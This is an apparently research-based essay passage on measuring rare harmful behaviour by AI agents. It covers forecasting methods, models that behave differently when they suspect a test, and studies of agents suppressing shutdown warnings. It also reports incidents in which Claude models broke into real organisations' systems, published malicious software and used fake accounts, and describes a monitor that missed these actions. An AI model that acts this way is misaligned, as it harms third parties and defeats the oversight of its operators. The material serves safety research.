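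*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the forecast of Jones and colleagues is usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 test scores. But the highest score depends partly on luck, and when it is averaged on a logarithmic scale, only about one query in 1,780 exceeds it. For the tenth-highest score, the gap is only 5%. The fitted line is therefore usually too steep, which makes the forecast too high. Consistent with this, only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability were too low.

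Overestimating the probability of a harmful answer is safer than underestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can leave real failures undetected, while overestimates can cause false alarms and send auditors to the wrong places.

The forecast can be too low if risk rises faster among the rarest queries than the line does, or if deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test set happens to lack. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a simulated agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts are harmless, but about 0.15% contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of the layouts with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three on average. A line fitted to the ten worst harmless layouts provides no information about the risk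 from those with many traps.

Forecasts can be too low on real queries as well. Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot users' prompts that were labeled toxic in a public dataset and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

One proposal is to train models to fail in ways the forecast can predict, which cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. Such training needs safeguards, because in one trial without them, the forecast improved but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

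Leaving a kind of query out of the test set is a particular problem for goal-directed systems because the forecast depends on near misses. A model that sometimes gives harmful answers to clumsy tricks will probably do so more often with clever ones, so testing the clumsy tricks is informative. But a system that waits for an opportunity, like one version of SketchyBot, may produce no near misses. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Its elicitation probability could be practically zero on every test query and close to one on the first convincing query from 2032. Extending a line through its ten highest test scores would not predict that jump. As Schwarzer and Niekum say, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecast based on those scores can succeed.

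However, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model waiting for a chance to cause a catastrophe will probably misjudge its situation now and then, so it would have a small but real chance of attempting one even in a test. A harmless model would have a far smaller chance, since it is very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. A good enough estimate of tiny probabilities could tell the two apart, even if it was off by a large factor. Hilton adds that testers could randomize the president's name and other details in fake news reports from 2032, rather than having to invent one convincing report. A few of the resulting reports would be convincing, and testers could then estimate the chance of harm across all of them.

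This would not work for every trigger. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the center, recalls an example in which an AI waits until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. The AI can easily check the factors, but testers can't produce them in advance, and random guesses would almost never include them. The center accepts that its estimates would miss such a case. The trigger still has a per-query probability, but nobody can measure it before the trigger is available.

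### Whose queries go into the average

The elicitation probability of a query depends only on the model and its settings. The average over all queries also depends on what people ask, which is the model's operational profile. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They used artificial prompts from several precisely defined distributions to estimate how often each model would produce an extremely long answer, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution. The researchers present these figures as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behavior.

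Developers can use real queries instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, stopped each one at a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

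The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

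Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled. New tools can create situations that don't appear in earlier conversations. A simulation can also miss rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

Studying the model's internal workings doesn't remove this dependence. The essay by the center's former researcher describes a hypothetical model that does harm only when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property turns up in two of 10,000 test prompts and the three are independent, they coincide about once in 125 billion prompts. If instead 1% of the prompts with one property also have the other two, they coincide once in 500,000. Inspecting the model alone couldn't determine which rate is right, because that depends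 on the people who write prompts.

### What counts as one use of an agent

A chatbot's reply to one message is an obvious unit of use. An agent may work for hours, and Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a request over a network. One use of an agent could therefore mean one call, one run or one hour of work.

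The choice of unit can greatly change the apparent risk. Suppose an operator records 3,000 runs of 300 actions each and finds 30 harmful actions, or one in 30,000. If each harmful action occurred in a different run, 1% of runs do harm. If all 30 were steps in a single break-in, only about 0.03% do. Multiplying the rate per action by 300, as if actions were independent, gives about 1% in both cases. The single break-in is the more natural pattern for a goal-directed system, because an agent that has started on a plan tends to take the next step. A rate per hour has a different flaw, because it doubles if faster chips let the agent do the same work in half the time.

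The best unit for a harm probability depends on the decision. Someone designing a monitor that checks every action needs to know how often actions are harmful, while someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs to know the chance that the run will do harm. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how harmful actions cluster within runs.

A whole run also has an elicitation probability. In principle, researchers could estimate it by starting the same task from the same state many times and counting the runs that end in harm, but this takes a lot of computing. To support a claim that at most one run in 10,000 ends in harm, they would need 30,000 runs without harm. If each run lasts three hours, that is about ten years of running time, though copies can work in parallel.

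Researchers also have to reset everything the agent can affect, and they can't reset the internet. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm they want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools' replies. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair of real and simulated runs, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But the record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes different actions, as it would if it broke out of its assigned task.

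The end of a run also needs a definition, because an agent may save notes and resume from them the next day. If one use is the period between full resets, as with reactor software, an agent that keeps its memory for months completes no uses in that time. Its operators would have to use a rate per task or per hour instead, and check whether that rate changes as the memory grows.

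## Two experiments on whether misbehaviour is choice or noise

Jones and colleagues' method forecasts how often a language model will do something harmful, but does not explain why. The reason matters when an agent moves to a new setting. If its harmful acts are random slips, the old rate is a fair guide to the new rate, but if they follow from incentives, such as a goal that conflicts with its operators' goals, the rate can change when the incentives change.

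Two studies from 2026 are relevant to whether misbehaviour is choice or noise. In one, researchers changed an agent's situation and checked whether it misbehaved more often. In the other, researchers ran models many times on the same task to see whether the models made the same mistake every time.

### Twelve changes to an agent's situation

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces that each give an AI agent an opportunity to act against people's wishes. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In one workplace, the agent chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the agent. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert about an AI as spam. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned"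 because a confused or cautious model might also do them.

The researchers varied 12 factors independently of one another. They call a factor strategic if it affects whether misbehaving would benefit an agent with its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding acts people wouldn't want |
| Whether the agent's goals conflict with people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
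| Whether the agent faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Label on the section for written reasoning |

The team ran 23 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and collected 628,653 runs. An AI judge decided whether each run contained the unsanctioned act. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, in which F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors:

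P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

The term b sets the baseline for a given AI model in a given workplace, and each c is the shift that one factor causes. In this statistical model, a factor multiplies the odds of misbehaving (the chance that the agent misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't) by the same amount whatever the baseline. According to UK AISI's plain-language summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would do so in 1.5% with one of these factors and 2.2% with both. If it started at 50%, the figures would be 60% and 69%.

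### How much of the behaviour was strategic

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much better the model predicted the results when it included them. Write A for the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B for the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C for the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C.

This share is the average of what the strategic factors add on their own (A) and what they add after the other factors (C − B), divided by the total (C). If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%.

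Six of the 23 models had too little data for this calculation. Across the other 17, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained behaviour, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%.

"Half" here means half of what these 12 factors explain, which may be much less than half of the behaviour. The team ran identical situations 30 times each, for a few combinations of AI model and workplace, to separate chance from causes they hadn't included. A larger statistical model that also included details specific to each workplace explained about half of the variation that wasn't due to chance. The 12 factors alone often explained much less.

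The split also depends on which factors the researchers chose, as UK AISI acknowledges. The date and the label had little effect, and replacing them with two more influential instructions would have lowered the strategic share without any change in the AI models.

Misbehaviour can be non-strategic without being random. Telling the agent not to do things people wouldn't want had one of the largest effects in the study, so an operator can change the harm rate by deleting that instruction, just as they can by creating a goal conflict. A rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another, whether or not the misbehaviour is strategic. A strategic explanation also predicts that, in untested situations, the agent will misbehave more when doing so serves its goals.

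The evidence for that prediction is mixed. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. But whether the act would work made little difference, though it should matter a great deal to an agent that cares about results. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' misbehaviour, but they caution that their cues about whether an act would work were subtle, so the models may have missed them. The prospect of human review also had weak and inconsistent effects.

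The researchers also sorted the models into four groups by capability, and found no clear trend in the strategic share. The most consistent change was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this came from one workplace, where a user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often held it back and asked the user to confirm when there was one, which might be good judgement. After the team excluded four workplaces where the unsanctioned act was ambiguous in this way, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the two most capable groups. This is weak evidence that agents become more strategic as they become more capable, and the study doesn't cover the stronger models released later in 2026.

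### Relative effects and absolute rates

The agents did the unsanctioned act in 21% of all runs, but that figure is almost useless as a per-use harm probability. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 89% of runs of one office-email scenario and in none of 1,448 runs of a variation on that scenario. The 21% is also an average over an operational profile that exists only in this study. The researchers put a goal conflict in 75% of runs and human review in only 25%, because they expected this to produce more misbehaviour. Their first versions of the workplaces had typically produced none, so they rewrote them until some appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen changes.

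For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on how much each factor changes the rate. They also argue that these changes distinguish between explanations better than the rate itself does. If an agent interferes with its own shutdown in a scenario designed to make it do so, it may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so clever that it could have led the agent to do almost anything. Removing only the threat of shutdown helps to tell these explanations apart. Similarly, if a new model interferes with shutdown less often than an old one, it may care less about self-preservation, or it may just be less willing to disrupt any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the same rate of interference, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown.

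Measuring changes can also mislead, through an error the paper calls circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the agent faces replacement, and runs each one 50 times. The true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in every version, with or without the threat. There is an 80% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 6% or more by luck. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%, and the threat will appear to have tripled the rate.

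To reduce this problem, the team tested their rewrites on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, rather than on the combination they most expected to cause misbehaviour. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the researchers acknowledge that the workplaces are still not typical of real use.

Someone deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know the baseline odds of harm, not only that a goal conflict multiplies them by 1.5. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, could supply a baseline for common kinds of misbehaviour, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

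### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, borrows a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

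The formula is easy to apply to harm. Score a run 1 if it does harm and 0 if it doesn't, so that the right answer is always 0. If the agent does harm with probability p in some situation, its average squared error there is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Over many situations,

error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

The three invented agents below each meet 100 equally common situations and do harm in 1% of runs overall.

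| Where the agent does harm | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time in every situation | 99% |
| Half the time in two situations, never in the rest | 50% |
| Every time in one situation, never in the rest | 0% |

The first agent is like a die, and the third is like the shutdown program with one fault. They have the same average harm rate but different error-incoherence. Error-incoherence is relevant to whether a harm rate will hold in a new setting, because the third agent's rate depends entirely on how often one situation comes up.

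Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they scored each automatic check as passed or failed and used squared error, as in the example above. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two alternatives gave similar results.

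The clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so this might reflect difficulty alone. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, even though accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may also reason for longer after it has gone wrong.

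Model size had no uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their errors shrank, and their bias fell faster than their variance.

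Hägele and colleagues conclude in a blog post that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If most failures were of this kind, engineers' methods for pumps would suit AI agents fairly well. Hägele and colleagues add that an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that people trained it to have, so they want more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended.

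### A large share of variance can hide a small, dangerous bias

Online critics objected that error-incoherence is only a ratio. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its squared bias is one in a million, 99.9% of its error is variance, but the rest may still be a consistent tendency to do something terrible. One of the authors replied that this would still be much better, because any wrong goal the model pursued would change from run to run and over time. That is true of the variance, but the bias, however small, is by definition the part that doesn't average out, and every copy of the model shares it.

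High variance can also occur alongside a strong response to incentives. Suppose an agent does harm in 3% of runs without a goal conflict and in 30% with one, and both situations are equally common. By the formula above, its error-incoherence is 72%, although the conflict makes harm ten times as likely. The two studies are therefore compatible, because incentives can affect how likely a model is to misbehave while chance still decides whether it does so on a given run. Critics gave the related example of a skilled game player who would score as highly incoherent because they vary their moves to stay unpredictable.

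Another objection was that the tasks leave out deceptive systems. An AI that hides a harmful aim could answer every test question correctly and add nothing to bias or variance. The author replied that deception counts as bias, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. This is true when the system acts on its aim, but multiple-choice questions and software repairs give it little reason to do so. The revised blog post acknowledges that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

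### Changing whether a model thinks it is in a test

Both studies rely on tests, and a model may act differently if it recognises one. In the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues checked, Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or believed it was in a test or artificial scenario 30% of the time. Their data were too weak to show whether this affected its misbehaviour.

Comparing runs with and without remarks about a possible test isn't enough to settle the matter. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times in a simulated AI laboratory. It secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference might arise because oddities in the scenario prompted both the suspicion and the sabotage.

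Abdelnabi and Salem ran a better experiment, which changes the belief and keeps the task the same, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). They found patterns in three open models' internal signals that go with awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the models worked, which is called steering. On harmful tasks involving real data, steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried them out. The effect differed between models, however, and on harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical, steering *towards* awareness raised the rate. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, the version of the paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, suggests this may be because models comply more readily when there seem to be no real consequences.

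Researchers can also tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how a model's values slant its answers without the answers revealing it. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the slant shrank greatly and the models mentioned testing more often. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which adding or removing statements of test awareness in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

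Test awareness might even make some models behave worse. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that models sometimes misbehave to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. When the team told models that they were dealing with real users, the models still classified between 15% and 55% of cases as evaluations. Baek and colleagues argue that a model trying to hide bad aims should behave well whenever it suspects a test, yet models told they are dealing with real users still misbehave. The team concedes that a sophisticated schemer might not act on every suspicion.

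### What this does to a measured rate

Let h be the chance of harm when a model takes a situation to be real, and g the chance when it takes the same situation to be a test. Suppose it suspects a test in a share t of test runs and a share r of real runs. Then

rate in tests = t × g + (1 − t) × h,

rate in real use = r × g + (1 − r) × h.

The invented figures below assume that h is 0.2% and that the model mistakes 5% of real runs for tests.

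| When the model suspects a test | Share of tests it recognises | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does harm half as often | 80% | 0.12% | 0.195% |
| It never does harm | 80% | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| It never does harm | 99% | 0.002% | 0.19% |
| It does harm twice as often | 80% | 0.36% | 0.21% |

If awareness only halves the chance of harm, as it might for Qwen3, the rate in real use is at most twice the measured rate. Many forecasts of rare behaviour have larger errors. The gap can be much wider for a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and nearly always recognises one. After 3,000 clean test runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate in tests, but with the figures in the third row, the rate in real use could be as high as 9.5%.

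It is hard to measure how many tests a model recognises. Donnelly and colleagues report results from UK AISI, which asked two models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only these spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

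Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal signals of six open models, but those signals had almost no relation to whether a model then wrote that it was in a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal signals could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

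Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by measuring the harm rate under each belief. The rate in real use is a weighted average of g and h, so it lies between them however many tests the model recognises. Test awareness hardly matters if the two are close, but if they are far apart, evaluators should report both instead of one blended figure. This works only if the intervention changes the model's belief and nothing else, and if the test tasks resemble the real ones. It is not yet clear that steering is precise enough. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that steering can make a model act as if it were in real use even when it recognises a test, but the behaviour studied was a harmless coding habit that the researchers had trained into the model.

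The same difficulty arises after release, when a model's behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being monitored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI point out that a model that behaves well mainly because of this belief will do so only where it holds it. For example, they say, a model working with sensitive data may conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged. An operator who turns off logging to protect customers' privacy could then raise the harm rate without changing the agent or its task. Researchers can investigate such effects in real incidents by re-running the model from a point in the recorded run (resampling) with signs of testing or monitoring added or removed.

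## Claude's attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published experiments on why the models had acted this way. The rate of this kind of conduct ranges from one in 69 million to about four in five, depending on what one counts.

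### The circumstances the incidents shared

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The same outside firm had built all of them, and four things were true of every incident:

- A configuration mistake had left the test connected to the live internet.
- The prompt told the model that it had no internet access.
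- The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the secret.
- The model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released models, as is usual in such tests.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
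| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine and read personal information | The model used up its token budget |

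Faults in the tests contributed to the last two incidents. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

### One in 47,002, or one in 69 million

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,002. The Opus 4.7 incident took place over four runs of one test, so counting runs instead of incidents gives six in 141,006, or one in 23,501. But the model mistook the same real company for its target in all four runs. They were not independent, and treating them as four separate failures would overstate the evidence.

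In August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic staff found some runs with internet access that their first search had missed. The fourth incident was among them. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security, training tasks and the logs of helper agents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

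Between July and September, the apparent rate per run fell almost 3,000-fold, even though Anthropic had found more harm. About 98% of the records in the wider search showed no sign of internet access, so they are weak evidence of what a model does when it can reach real systems. If only the 9.2 million flagged records are counted, the rate is one in 1.3 million. The unit being counted also changed, since a helper agent's log may cover a small part of a job, while each harmful run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

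Sampling error matters less than the choice of records. If the first three incidents were independent events at a constant rate, a standard 95% interval for that rate would extend from one in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000, a 14-fold range.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four one time in twenty. The count also depends on which harms qualify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, that Anthropic considers significantly less severe. Including them would raise the rate.

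The seven runs came from four different models. A rate pooled across them may not match any one model's rate, just as the 2.7% rate in the abacavir trial matched neither the rate for carriers nor the rate for non-carriers.

### The sum over circumstances

A model's average harm probability has the same form as the failure probability of reactor software. Write c for a set of circumstances, P(c) for the share of uses in which they arise, and P(harm | c) for the conditional harm probability. Then

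harm probability = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c).

The rates from Anthropic's searches estimate the whole sum for the mix of tasks and models each search covered. They can't be split into their two factors without more information. Suppose all six harmful runs in the July count came from the shared circumstances. The conditional harm probability was 50% if only 12 of the 141,006 runs met those circumstances, but 0.1% if 6,000 did. The number that met them can't be worked out from the total, which includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it found a way or had a reason to look.

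Researchers can estimate the conditional probability separately by deliberately putting a model in the relevant circumstances. UK AISI unintentionally did something close to this in July 2026, when it ran a security challenge 122 times on several models and gave them live internet access to make the test realistic. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

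XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the remaining unsanctioned actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took them in one of 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Even Mythos 5's 21% averages runs under different circumstances. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of 10 such runs, which XenoSpectrum counts separately from the attacks on outsiders.

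### Replications in simulation

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incidents, in which the only solution to the task lay outside its stated scope. An AI auditor simulated the internet. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

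These figures are for one kind of situation. Anthropic also simulated ordinary programming jobs that a model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, none of the three models attacked. Mythos 5's conditional harm probability was therefore 82%, 59% or zero, depending on the scenario and on what counted as harm.

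*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate 100-scenario simulation that UK AISI built. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The Mythos 5 result is fairly close to Anthropic's 82%, but the two results for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 110. Anthropic used different scenarios and counted a wider range of harmful acts, which may explain part of the gap. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test.

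| Figure | Part of the sum it informs |
|---|---|
| One harmful run in 23,501 | The total, for the tests and models in Anthropic's first search |
| One harmful run per 69 million transcripts | The total, for a much broader mix of work |
| 21% of Mythos 5's runs at UK AISI | A conditional probability, with deliberate access to the real internet |
| 82% of Mythos 5's runs in Anthropic's simulation | A conditional probability, when the task has no permitted solution |
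| 60% of Mythos 5's runs in UK AISI's simulation | A conditional probability, when earlier attempts at the task have failed |

These figures don't measure how often such circumstances arise in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't know how often they do, though it thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Splitting the sum also shows that training changes how likely a model is to do severe harm in the shared circumstances, while isolating the tests changes how often those circumstances arise. If 100 test runs in a million met the circumstances and Anthropic's simulated rates applied to them, Mythos 5 would do severe harm in 82 of those runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33. If testers kept Mythos 5 but closed nine out of ten accidental internet connections, the number would fall from 82 to about 8.

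Safeguards add a third factor, the chance that a harmful act gets past them. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents reported in July. But that chance can also depend on what the model does. A separate monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

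### Resampling the recorded runs

Resampling preserves more of the original incident than a simulation built from scratch, which may leave out whatever mattered. Researchers cut off the record of a real run at a chosen point and have the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in harm estimates the probability of harm given everything the model had seen and done up to that point. Researchers can then change one piece of evidence and see whether the share changes.

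Like importance sampling, this makes a rare event common enough to study, but it gives only one factor of the probability:

P(harm by way of this point) = P(reaching this point) × P(harm | this point).

If one run in a million reaches a point from which 80% of runs cause harm, those runs add less than one in a million to the average harm rate.

Anthropic resampled the three incidents it had reported in July, and different evidence mattered to each model.

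| Model and starting point | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% of continuations engaged with the company's system |
| | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% did |
| | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% did, nearly all only reading from it |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% did |
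| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% acted outside the test |
| | Hints that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% uploaded the software by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
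| | Real company's name replaced with a fictitious one | 0% stopped |
| | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | 100% stopped |
| | A statement in its reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% stopped |

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It usually assumed that it had permission, and evidence that it didn't changed its actions. For Mythos 5, the hints changed its statements much more than its actions. At the point shown in the table, the hints increased the share of continuations mentioning that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test as often as before.

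How often Mythos 5 stopped also depended on where the researchers placed a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. A list of circumstances that recorded only whether the model had received the reminder would not capture this difference.

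Järviniemi and colleagues did a similar experiment on the worst run from UK AISI's own tests. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

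With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It attacked anyway when the researchers let it continue the task. Anthropic's internal model was similarly inconsistent. In 225 of 300 answers it said it wouldn't proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. So asking a model what it would do is a poor way to estimate a conditional harm probability, even when the model correctly identifies the harm.

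Resampling can also show how other models would respond from the same point in a run. Opus 5 always held back from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and it held back about half the time from the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company. But it almost always went ahead from the point where the internal model had begun attacking its neighbours. No single per-use harm probability for Opus 5 would predict all three results.

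These estimates also have weaknesses. The record may already contain harmful acts, and a model may simply continue the pattern. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the replies from outside systems. AI graders sorted the results, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. When a newer model continues an older model's run, it also starts from decisions it might never have made itself.

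### The model that stopped

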